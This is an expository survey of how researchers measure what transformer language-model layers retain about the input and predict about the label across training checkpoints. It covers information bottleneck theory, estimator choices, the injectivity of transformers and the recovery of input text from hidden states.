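# Measuring What Language Model Layers Keep of the Input and Predict of the Label During Training

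## Layers, checkpoints and the information plane

A neural network turns an input into an answer through a series of layers, each of which produces a set of numbers. Researchers can use information theory to measure how much these numbers retain about the input and how much they predict about the correct answer. Repeating both measurements for each layer at successive points in training tracks what the network keeps and discards as it learns. Researchers first tried this on classifiers with a few dozen neurons. They now do it on language models with billions of weights, where almost every step is harder.

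### Inside a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It works one token at a time, so the probability of a text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Most text generators use a decoder-only transformer, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains component by component.

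The model first looks up a vector for each token, its embedding. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block computes, for every position in the text, a weighted mixture of the vectors at that position and at earlier ones. Later positions are off limits, since they contain the answer. A feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector already there instead of replacing it, an arrangement known as the residual connection. Write Z_ℓ for the vector that layer ℓ outputs at some position, and A_ℓ and F_ℓ for the contributions of attention and the feed-forward network. Then

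Z_ℓ = Z_{ℓ−1} + A_ℓ + F_ℓ.

Z_ℓ denotes the hidden representation at layer ℓ, either a single vector or the set of vectors for a whole text. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model family, has 64 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers, so a text of 512 tokens yields 32,768 vectors across all layers, or about 168 million numbers.

Each transformer layer adds its output to its input, so information survives from layer to layer by default. A layer can still remove information by adding the negative of something an earlier layer added, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) reported hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the additive form to ensure that information survives, but whether a layer discards any has to be measured.

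After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. The label at each position is the token that actually comes next in the training text, so nobody has to annotate the data. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label. After each batch of text, an optimiser shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the average loss.

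A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in this process. Researchers can load it and run text through it to recover the representations the model had at that moment, so they can study training after it has finished. *Pythia* (2023) presents a suite of models built for this purpose. All of them saw the same data in the same order, and researchers can link each checkpoint to the exact text that preceded it. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 Pythia checkpoints. The first is step 0, the untrained network. The step number then doubles from 1 to 512, and the spacing later becomes 10,000 steps.

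Frequent checkpoints early in training are useful because researchers expect the fastest change then, but not every release includes them. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), OLMo-3-7B has a checkpoint roughly every 4 billion tokens, while Apertus-8B has one roughly every 210 billion. Researchers therefore can't use the public checkpoints to study how Apertus changed within its first 210 billion tokens.

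### Entropy and mutual information

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, gave uncertainty a number. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x).

Entropy is in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural. A variable with four equally likely values has an entropy of 2 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which value occurred.

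The conditional entropy H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Z. To compute it, take the entropy of X among the cases that share a value of Z, and average over the values of Z, weighting each by its probability. Mutual information is the difference that knowing Z makes:

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z).

Mutual information is symmetric, so H(Z) − H(Z|X) gives the same result, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. It also stays the same under any invertible transformation of either variable, such as rotating or rescaling all of a layer's vectors. This is convenient because such changes need not matter to the model. However, mutual information does not measure how hard the information is to extract. An orderly arrangement of the inputs and a scrambled one have the same mutual information as long as each input keeps a distinct vector.

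For example, let X be one of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, all equally likely, and let the label Y be "low" for 1 and 2 and "high" for 3 and 4. Then H(X) = 2 bits and H(Y) = 1 bit. Suppose a representation Z keeps only the label. Someone who sees Z = "low" knows only that the input was 1 or 2, so one bit of uncertainty about the input remains. Thus H(X|Z) = 1 bit and I(X;Z) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit, half of the information in the input. No uncertainty about the label remains, so I(Z;Y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit, all of the information in the label.

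### The information bottleneck

What mattered, in the example, depended entirely on Y. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, built a general theory of relevance on this observation. Their running case is speech. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, yet it loses nothing if the words are what one cares about; if one wants to identify the speaker, it loses nearly everything. Older theories of lossy compression required the user to write down in advance how bad each kind of error was. Tishby and his co-authors replaced that with a second variable, Y, and asked for the representation that minimises

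I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term penalizes every bit kept about the input, and the second rewards every bit that predicts the label. The number β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. At β = 0, prediction is not rewarded, and the best policy is to map every input to the same point. As β grows, it becomes worth keeping finer distinctions between inputs, provided they help to predict Y. The objective for the four numbers is as follows.

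| What Z keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Objective at β = 0.5 | Objective at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number itself | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Only the label | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Only whether the number is odd or even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The empty representation has the lowest value at β = 0.5. The label-only representation has the lowest value at β = 2 and at any larger β, because the second bit of the input adds no information about the label. The odd-or-even representation keeps as much information about the input as the label-only one, but none about the label.

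The theory also describes the best representation when the map from input to representation may involve chance:

p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)]).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The formula maps an input x with high probability to values z that predict nearly the same label distribution as x does. Inputs that predict the same distribution, such as 1 and 2 in the example, end up together. Because p(z) and p(y|z) depend on p(z|x), one solves the equations by updating each in turn until they agree, which requires the full joint distribution of X and Y. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, judge that solving them for complicated distributions seems infeasible even numerically, especially from samples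 alone.

### What a chain of layers can lose

Suppose that Z depends on the label only by way of the input, so that the three form a chain Y → X → Z. The data processing inequality then states that I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y): no processing of X can add information about Y. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied this to networks in which each layer takes its input from the previous one alone. For k such layers,

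I(X;Y) ≥ I(Z₁;Y) ≥ I(Z₂;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(Z_k;Y),

and likewise H(X) ≥ I(X;Z₁) ≥ … ≥ I(X;Z_k) when the input is discrete. A layer that merges 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 has lost the label for good, whatever the later layers do. A layer that merges 1 with 2 has lost only input information.

The residual connection is one of two details that determine whether the inequality applies to a transformer. The attention output A_ℓ alone is not a link in the chain, because the next state also depends on Z_{ℓ−1}. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) gives the usual remedy of treating whole residual blocks as the links.

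The other detail is attention, which moves information between positions. In the scheme that *InfoFlow* (2026) proposes, each position starts with information about its own token only and can draw on more input positions as depth increases. The chain therefore holds for the vectors at all positions taken together, but not for the vector at a single position, whose information about the preceding text and the next token can rise from layer to layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers can at best learn which token tends to follow which, and the layers above the embedding improve on that by bringing in context. So when a measurement concerns single positions, a curve that rises with depth is not a sign of a faulty estimate.

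The inequality also compares layers only within one checkpoint. It does not constrain how the information in a given layer changes between checkpoints, which is what matters for studying training.

### The information plane

The information plane plots I(X;Z) on the horizontal axis and I(Z;Y) on the vertical, with one point per layer and checkpoint. In the example, the label-only representation is at (1, 1), the full copy at (2, 1), the odd-or-even one at (1, 0) and the empty one at the origin. Z gets information about the label only through the input, so no point can lie above the diagonal or higher than I(X;Y). Within this region, the information bottleneck gives a tighter frontier, with one optimal point for each β. Representations below the frontier keep input information that does not help predict the label.

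For a simple feed-forward classifier, the layers of one checkpoint form a path that starts near the upper right and moves left and down with depth, never right or up. Training moves the whole path. A layer moves up as it gets better at predicting the label and left as it drops detail about the input.

The true frontier is hard to locate for natural language. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) plotted checkpoints of current language models on the plane, but they could compute the frontier only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, so they used the diagonal instead. As they acknowledge, the diagonal is generally the looser limit, so a model's distance from it can overstate how much the model could still improve.

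Tishby and Zaslavsky expected movement to the left because of a bound on how much a layer's label information can be overestimated. The estimate from n training examples can exceed the true value by an amount of order K|Y|/√n, where |Y| is the number of labels and K is roughly 2 to the power I(X;Z), the effective number of distinct representations. Each bit of input information that a layer drops halves the possible excess. They concluded that compression is necessary for generalisation, meaning good performance on examples outside the training set. This does not follow from the bound, because the error can be small even when the bound is loose.

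### The experiment of 2017

The idea became a research programme when Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) plotted trained networks in the information plane in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. They chose a problem small enough to enumerate every input. Each input was 12 binary digits, representing 12 points spread over a sphere, so there were 4,096 equally likely inputs and the input entropy was 12 bits. A rule unaffected by rotations of the sphere labelled each input 0 or 1, with slight randomness, so the input carried about 0.99 bits of information about the label.

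The networks had up to seven fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron of the layer before, with widths of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2. Their neurons used the hyperbolic tangent, a function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. To measure information, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins, replaced each neuron's output with its bin, and treated the pattern of bins across a layer as one discrete variable. They then ran all 4,096 inputs through the network and counted the patterns. Because they knew the exact distribution of inputs and labels, there was no sampling error, and binning was the only approximation. They repeated the procedure for 50 random initialisations, each with a different random selection of training patterns.

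The 50 networks followed similar paths. For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training set), the layers gained information about the label. Over the rest of the run, up to about 10,000 epochs, they slowly lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second part the compression phase. The training objective did not require compression, and they attributed it to noise. At around epoch 350, the average gradient, the signal that lowers the error, became small relative to its fluctuations from batch to batch. They argued that the weights then moved almost at random among settings with low training error, and that such movement tends to blur distinctions the labels do not require.

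They believed that compression was largely responsible for the fact that deep networks do not overfit. In their own experiment, however, whether compression helped or hurt depended on how much data the network had. When they trained on 85 per cent of the patterns, label information mostly kept rising during compression. With only 5 per cent, about 200 patterns, compression reduced label information, and they attributed most of the overfitting in that case to the compression phase.

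Other researchers soon disputed both the generality of the compression phase and its link to generalisation, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy recount. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's 2017 information planes come from synthetic rules. They used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, only to check how gradients behave, although Conklin and colleagues describe the 2017 networks as trained on it.

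### What a measurement on a language model has to settle

Language models lack almost everything that made that experiment easy. Nobody can list every possible input or write down the joint distribution of inputs and labels, and the vectors are hundreds of times wider. Drawing the plane for a series of checkpoints requires answering these questions, in roughly this order.

1. What are X, Y and Z? The input could be the current token or the whole preceding context, the label could be the next token, a longer continuation or a property such as sentiment, and the representation could be one position's vector or all of them. Conklin and colleagues took windows of one to four tokens on each side and averaged over all layers.
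2. Which quantity can change at all? A trained network usually computes Z from X without any randomness, and the exact value of I(X;Z) may then be the same at every checkpoint.
3. Which estimator will approximate the chosen quantity, and at what resolution? Thirty bins per neuron is workable for a layer of ten neurons and hopeless for one of 5,120.
4. Which checkpoints, and which text? Conklin and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of web text through every model, and they offer the results as comparable with one another, not as true entropies.
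5. Do the numbers mean the same thing in models of different width, depth or design? An estimator with fixed settings can respond to the number of dimensions as well as to what the vectors encode.
6. If a layer's point moves left, has the model found an abstraction, stored its training text in a more compact form, or only changed the geometry to which the estimator responds?

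## Choosing what counts as input, label and representation

In image classification, the data set fixes the input X as the picture and the label Y as the name of what it shows. In a text, each token is both the label for the tokens before it and part of the input for predicting the tokens after it, so researchers have to choose where X and Y start and end. They also have to choose which of the model's many vectors to use as the representation Z.

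The choice of label can determine whether probe accuracy rises or falls during training. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained probes, small predictors that recover a property from frozen vectors, on checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Probes for a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, were already accurate at the earliest checkpoints and improved slightly as the models trained. Probes on the same vectors for the word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") were most accurate at early checkpoints and tended to get worse.

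### One position in one sentence

As an example, we measure at the position of "good" in the sentence "The film was not good at all, sadly." If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the options are as follows.

| Choice | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| One token | good | at |
| Two tokens | not good | at all |
| Three tokens | was not good | at all , |
| Four tokens | film was not good | at all , sadly |
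| All the text on that side | The film was not good | at all , sadly . |
| Task label (sentiment) | any of the above | negative |

The word "not" determines the sentiment here, but X does not include it when X is only the current token. Storing "not" at this position therefore does not raise a layer's I(X;Z). If Y is the next token, information about sentiment counts only as far as it helps predict "at".

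### Input: the current token, an n-gram or the whole context

The whole context is the natural choice for X, because the model computes its vector from all of it, but this choice makes H(Z|X) hard to estimate. The estimate requires several vectors that share the same X, and most long contexts occur only once in a sample of text. A single vector shows no variation, so the estimate would be close to its minimum for every model and checkpoint, whatever the vectors encoded.

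Conklin and colleagues therefore shorten the context to an n-gram, a run of n consecutive tokens. They first estimate H(Z) from the vectors at all positions. To measure information about the current token, they group the vectors by that token, so that all the vectors for "good" are in one group. They estimate the entropy within each group, average these entropies weighted by group size, and subtract the average from H(Z). For two tokens, they split each group by the preceding token, which separates "not good" from "very good", and they continue in this way up to four tokens. Z is the vector at a single position regardless of the length of the n-gram.

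They call this back-off, after a 1987 method by Katz that shortens an n-gram until it occurs in the corpus. Unlike Katz, they keep the estimates for different lengths separate.

Data soon becomes sparse as n-grams get longer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, while 10,000 samples of up to 512 tokens contain at most about 5 million positions. Conklin and colleagues found that the estimates for one, two and three tokens began to settle by 5,000 samples. Their four-token estimates were less reliable, and they included these only for reference. A group of two or three vectors usually looks less varied than the population it comes from, so sparse data tends to lower the estimate of H(Z|X) and raise that of I(X;Z).

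Because the groups are nested, the chain rule for mutual information can separate what each extra token adds. Write C for the current token and P for the preceding one. Then

I(Z; C, P) = I(Z; C) + I(Z; P | C).

The last term is the information that the preceding token adds once the current token is known. It equals the two-token estimate minus the one-token estimate. Suppose a text has four equally common phrases: "red car", "old car", "red door" and "old door". If a layer gives each phrase its own vector at the noun, the vector carries 2 bits of information about the pair, 1 from the noun and 1 added by the adjective. If the layer instead gives both "car" phrases one vector and both "door" phrases another, the noun still accounts for 1 bit, but the adjective adds nothing.

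The added information can be much smaller than what the vector holds about the preceding token. "York" usually follows "New", so when the current token is "York", the preceding token adds little even if the vector encodes "New" clearly.

Conklin and colleagues divide each term by H(Z) to get its share of the total. The residual is H(Z) minus the four-token estimate. In the OLMo 2 models, most of the information fell within the four-token window, and the smallest model had a larger share for the current token than the bigger ones. Conklin and colleagues think the residual likely encodes finer distinctions from the rest of the context. Some of it may instead come from their soft-entropy estimator, which spreads each vector over several bins, so even a single vector has some entropy.

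### Label: the next token or the text that follows

The training loss at each position scores the prediction of the next token, so that token is the obvious choice for Y. Conklin and colleagues argue for using all of the following text instead. During training, the model makes its predictions for all positions in parallel, using the true preceding tokens (teacher forcing). Later positions can attend to the vector at position t, so part of the gradient from their losses flows back through attention to that vector. Since every later loss helps shape the vector, Conklin and colleagues count every later token as part of its output. In practice, they cut Y to the same number of tokens as X.

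Experiments support the claim about gradients. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) trained transformers while blocking the gradients from later losses to earlier positions. They built an artificial task in which the model does best by computing something at one position that only later positions need. Models trained normally nearly solved it, with a loss of at most 0.096. With blocked gradients the loss was between 0.97 and 1.26, compared with 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. Blocking made much less difference in small language models such as GPT-2, which suggests that the features useful for the next token were mostly useful later as well. The effect of blocking grew with scale and was no longer negligible in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters.

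Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, divided the gradient into three parts for any chosen vector. The direct part comes from the next-token loss at the vector's position, and the pre-cached part comes from later losses through attention. The shared part bypasses the vector but changes the same weights, because a transformer uses one set of weights at every position. They used this division to study how a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello came to represent squares that had no bearing on the legal next moves. The direct part had no clear influence on how the model represented these squares, but the pre-cached part had a positive influence (a 95 per cent interval of 0.55 to 3.05 on their scale), as did the shared part (2.93 to 9.91).

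But a gradient from a later loss can also train the model to store facts about the past for use at later positions, so it doesn't necessarily put information about later tokens into the vector. In one of Rofin and colleagues' toy tasks, the feature that required pre-cached gradients was whether the preceding token was "A", which is information about the input. The vector at position t depends only on the text up to t, so it can contain information about the following text only as far as the earlier text predicts it.

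In ordinary text, a model's representations do not seem to carry much information about tokens far ahead. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained linear probes to predict the token that a model would generate k steps later. Accuracy fell steadily with k, and at eight steps it was no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies, at every layer of the three models they tested. In rhyming couplets, the final rhyme came on average eight tokens after the line break, yet probes at the line break predicted it far better than the eight-step probes predicted tokens in general text. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports a similar decline over the next eight tokens of models' written reasoning, with a longer reach only in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern. A window of a few tokens is therefore a reasonable Y for web text, but it may miss a good deal in text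 with a fixed form. A more flexible predictor than these probes might also find more information about later tokens.

Widening X and Y together also changes the shape of the training curve. With one-token windows, OLMo 2 7B lost input information late in pretraining while its label information held steady. With three- or four-token windows, both declined. Conklin and colleagues suggest this happens because longer stretches of text before and after a position have nearly the same distribution, so a model can hardly compress one without compressing the other. If so, the difference between the curves comes partly from the definition of Y.

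### Label: a property of the text

Y can also be a task label, such as the sentiment of a review. Conklin and colleagues used human preference data with two continuations for each prompt, one that raters preferred and one that they rejected, and grouped the vectors by this label. A label with two equally common values has only 1 bit of entropy, so I(Z;Y) cannot exceed 1 bit, and its size is not comparable with that of next-token information.

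In an early example, *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019) studied BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides. They studied it before and after fine-tuning, or further training on a specific task. At each layer, they averaged the vectors of all input tokens and estimated the information between this average and the task label. The tasks were judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, whether a film review is positive, and whether two sentences are paraphrases.

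Before fine-tuning, the estimates were close to zero at every layer for all three tasks, except for a small value at the last layer for sentiment in film reviews. After fine-tuning, they were much higher. They rose sharply in the last layers for acceptability and sentiment, and gradually through the middle and last layers for paraphrases.

The estimates of label information before fine-tuning are probably too low. A classifier trained on BERT's frozen vectors labelled 93.0 per cent of the film reviews correctly, compared with 93.5 per cent after fine-tuning. If the two labels are equally common, an accuracy of 93 per cent requires at least 0.63 bits of information about the label. That classifier used the separate vectors of all tokens and a mixture of layers, and averaging the vectors may have lost some of this information. However, simple classifiers trained on the averaged vectors also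 improved with depth before fine-tuning, at least for the single-sentence tasks, so the averaged vectors still contained some information about the label. Peters and colleagues had checked that their estimator gave zero for random labels, but this check cannot show whether the estimator misses information that is present. The results are therefore better evidence that fine-tuning made label information easier to detect than that BERT's vectors lacked it before.

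### Representation: one position, a pooled vector or a whole layer

Z can be the vector at one position, an average over positions, or the vectors at all positions together.

When the representation is taken from a single position, results depend on which positions are sampled. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained probes on two Llama models to recover nearby tokens, from three positions back to one ahead. At the last token of multi-token words, such as "northeastern" (four tokens in Llama-2-7b), the probes' accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. Other tokens did not show this drop, so an average over all positions would partly hide it. Results also depend on which part of the layer is probed. In the middle layers, Li and Subramani's probes for a word's dictionary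 form were about 60 to 90 per cent accurate on the full residual vector, but only about 20 to 40 per cent on the output of attention alone.

To measure a property of a whole sentence, researchers commonly represent the sentence by the last token's vector or the mean of all its token vectors. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by testing whether a sentence's vector was closer to a paraphrase's than to that of a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. In models not specially trained to produce sentence embeddings, the mean generally did better, though on one of the two data sets the last token was often comparable. Neither vector can contain more information about the label than the whole layer does, since both are computed from it.

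When Z is a whole layer, one position can dominate the result. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured how evenly a layer's vectors spread over different directions, using an entropy that gives more weight to longer vectors. In the middle layers of many models, the special token that marks the start of the text has a vector hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others. In LLaMA3 8B the entropy fell to 0.02 bits, but it stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits when they removed the first-layer feed-forward network's contribution to that token. The layer's apparent compression therefore came from a token that carries no information about the text.

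### Why information can return at one position

In the film example, the embedding at "good" contains no trace of "not" beyond what "good" itself suggests. An attention block can then copy information about "not" from the position of that word, and information at "good" rises. If a later layer overwrites this information, another attention block can fetch it again. In symbols, with a second subscript for the position,

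Z_{ℓ+1,t} = f(Z_{ℓ,1}, …, Z_{ℓ,t}),

so the vector at t depends on all the vectors up to t in the layer below. Even information about the current token can return in this way. In a left-to-right model, no earlier position has processed that token, but the earlier text often predicts it.

The data processing inequality holds for the layer as a whole. Copying "not" from one position to another adds no information, because the layer already contained it. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that the vectors at all positions in one layer determine everything the model computes afterwards. When they transplanted any layer's vectors from one run into another, the second run's output distribution matched the first's exactly.

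The data processing inequality can fail when a connection skips the measured layer. U-Nets, a type of image-processing network, send data directly from early layers to late ones, so a late layer can contain information that a middle layer has lost. *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets* (2021) found that some of the data processing inequalities fail in these networks, as expected.

### One architecture, three training objectives

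*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* by Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) was the first detailed study of single positions in transformers. They trained the same six-layer network on the same data, from the same initial weights, for translation, left-to-right prediction and masked prediction, in which the model must recover hidden or replaced tokens. X was the token at the measured position. Y was the next token for the left-to-right model and the original token for the masked model. The translation encoder had no Y of its own, because a separate decoder produces the output words.

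Voita and colleagues collected vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted them into 10,000 clusters at each layer. They measured the mutual information between each vector's cluster and its token.

| Objective | Information about the current token, with depth | Information about the output token, with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Falls slightly | Not measured |
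| Left-to-right prediction | Falls steeply | Rises |
| Masked prediction | Falls, then recovers in the top two layers | Rises |

The recovery in the masked model depends on whether the input X and the label Y are the same token. Voita and colleagues first left the input tokens intact, so the input and output tokens were the same. When they repeated the measurement at positions where a random token had replaced the original, information about the input token fell with depth while information about the output token rose. The top layers were therefore producing the label, which looked like recovered input in the first measurement only because the two tokens were identical. They attribute the extra information about the output token to the other tokens in the context.

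The 2019 left-to-right model steadily lost information about the current token across its layers, but the pattern is less regular in newer models. Rizwan and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the current token at each layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models. Accuracy fell towards the middle of the network, partly recovered, and fell again near the end. Attention may have brought some of the information back, but a linear probe can also improve when a layer makes information it already had easier to read.

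*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) extends the comparison of objectives to diffusion language models, which refine a whole sequence from noise instead of writing from left to right. Models trained this way from the start had more redundant early layers, in which different tokens also had very similar vectors. The paper describes separating the effect of the objective from the effects of architecture and initialisation as a central difficulty. Voita and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training all their models themselves.

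### What to record

Another researcher needs the following details to repeat the measurement.

- **Text.** Give the data set, the number and maximum length of the samples, and the tokeniser. Two tokenisers can split the same word differently, so "three tokens" may cover different text in different models. Also give any frequency filter, such as Voita and colleagues' restriction to 1,000 tokens.
- **Input.** State the number of tokens in X and whether it includes the current one. Explain how the analysis treats rare n-grams and positions too near the start of a text to have a full window.
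- **Label.** State the number of tokens in Y and whether they come from the original text or from the model's own output. For a task label, give its source and its entropy. For a masked model, say whether the input token at the measured position was hidden, replaced or intact.
- **Representation.** Name the layer and whether Z is the residual vector or the output of one component. List the positions used, say whether they include the first token, and describe any averaging over positions or layers.

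## Why exact input information stays constant, and what is measured instead

In an ordinary language model, the exact value of I(X;Z) is almost certainly the same at every layer and checkpoint, even in the untrained network, so computing it at each one would be wasted effort. The curves that researchers publish vary because they show something other than this exact value.

### When a network keeps everything

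Because a trained network usually involves no randomness, each input has exactly one vector. A function is injective if it never gives two different inputs the same output. If the map from inputs to vectors is injective, Z identifies X, no uncertainty about the input remains, and

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z) = H(X) − 0 = H(X).

Training can move the vectors anywhere without changing I(X;Z), as long as no two inputs share a vector. X and Z then determine each other, so they contain the same information about anything else, including the label, and I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). Every layer at every checkpoint therefore sits at the same point in the exact information plane.

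The exact information stays constant even if X is defined more narrowly. A vector that identifies the whole context also identifies its last three tokens, so its exact information about that three-token window equals the window's entropy. In a sample of n different texts with equal weight, H(X) is log n. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (Alomrani, 2021) points out that the exact information is then log n throughout training, whatever the model. For 10,000 texts, it is 13.3 bits.

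With continuous inputs, the exact value of I(X;Z) is infinite. Suppose X can be any number between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and Z is a copy of it. Dividing the range into two equal bins gives 1 bit of information, four bins give 2 bits, and 2^k bins give k bits, so the total grows without limit as the bins get smaller. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that in networks without randomness whose activation functions always increase, such as the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), I(X;Z) is infinite for continuous inputs and constant for discrete ones. Text is made of discrete tokens, so the constant case is the relevant one here.

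### Why transformers almost never merge two prompts

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer almost never gives two different prompts the same internal representation, even though some of its components lose information when taken alone. Layer normalisation, which gives every vector a standard mean and spread, produces nearly the same output for a vector and for its double. Attention averages many vectors into one.

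Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers with a finite vocabulary, a maximum context length and at least one attention head per layer. The components must be real-analytic, meaning that each function equals a power series near every point. The initial weights must come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one, no two different prompts up to the maximum length have the same vector at the last position of the final layer.

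To prove this, take two prompts s and s′ and write r(s; θ) for the final vector of s when the weights are θ. Define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

The prompts collide exactly where h is zero. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume. So one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out the first case. If the prompts end in different tokens, giving those tokens different embeddings and switching off the rest of the network separates them. If they differ only earlier, an attention head can make the last position attend almost entirely to the first token where they differ. Randomly drawn weights therefore have zero probability of making s and s′ collide. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair collides is also zero.

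Collisions still have probability zero after any finite number of training steps, because the weights still have a density. A gradient step moves the weights θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η the step size. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that this map can stretch and bend the space of weights but cannot flatten a region that has volume into one that has none. The argument holds for any choice of training batches.

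The result extends to earlier layers. All the vectors in one layer together determine the final vector, so they must differ whenever the final vectors do. In the embedding layer, the vector at a single position contains only its own token. But the attention construction works with one layer, so from the first layer onwards the vector at a position almost surely identifies all the text up to that position. In the film example, the vector at "good" identifies "The film was not good" after one layer. When information appears to leave a position and return in measurements with probes or clusters, it has become harder and then easier to detect with those methods.

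### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is stated for plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with variants such as Adam, which also keeps running averages of past gradients. ReLU, an activation function that outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged, is not real-analytic, but this matters little in practice because all 18 language models in a survey by Nikolaou and colleagues used real-analytic activation functions.

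A designer can also create collisions deliberately by giving two vocabulary items exactly the same embedding, so that swapping one for the other changes nothing in the network. Random initialisation has zero probability of producing two identical embeddings. The common practice of tying the embedding matrix to the output matrix is different, because it can leave every token with its own vector.

Rounding is a more serious limit because the proof assumes exact real numbers. A vector of 5,120 16-bit numbers can take at most 2^81,920 values. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible texts exceeds this limit once texts are longer than about 5,250 tokens, so some long texts must share a vector at a single position. Most of these texts would be meaningless strings, so we can't infer from this count whether ordinary texts ever collide.

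Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions by comparing the last-position vectors of every pair among 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, about 5 billion pairs in all. Their main tests covered six models or model families, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, and they found no collisions at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They then extended each of the ten prompts with the closest vectors with every token in the vocabulary. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again they found no collisions. The closest pairs they inspected were mostly pieces of code that differed only in line breaks at the end.

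They repeated the test on models with weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits, which the proof does not cover. They again found no collisions, and the smallest distances in the final layer were larger than at full precision. So for ordinary prompts, the exact input information appears to be constant in practice as well as in theory.

### Recovering the text

If the vectors identify the text, it should be possible to recover the text from them. SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, does this using the vectors at all positions in one layer. The vector at position 1 depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that vector. It then finds the second token in the same way, given the first, and continues through the text. For a text of T tokens, the number of trials is at most T times the vocabulary size, and using gradients to choose which candidates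 to try first makes the search much shorter.

On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds. Trying candidates in random order took over an hour. The method tolerates errors in the vectors as long as each error is less than half the smallest distance between the vectors that different next tokens would produce. Exact recovery therefore depends on distinguishing vectors that are close together.

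Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a less exact search. They also worked from GPT-2's final-layer vectors at all positions, but at each position they optimised a vector that could take any value and converted it to a token only at the end. With up to 1,000 optimisation steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, they recovered 66.9 per cent of 10-token web prompts exactly. Doubling the steps and allowing 10,000 candidates raised this to 97.5 per cent. Most failures involved common function words, whose embeddings have many close neighbours. The final-layer vectors still contained the information needed to recover the prompts, so the errors came from the search. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts on which they compared the methods, taking 0.65 seconds per token against 17.8 or more for theirs.

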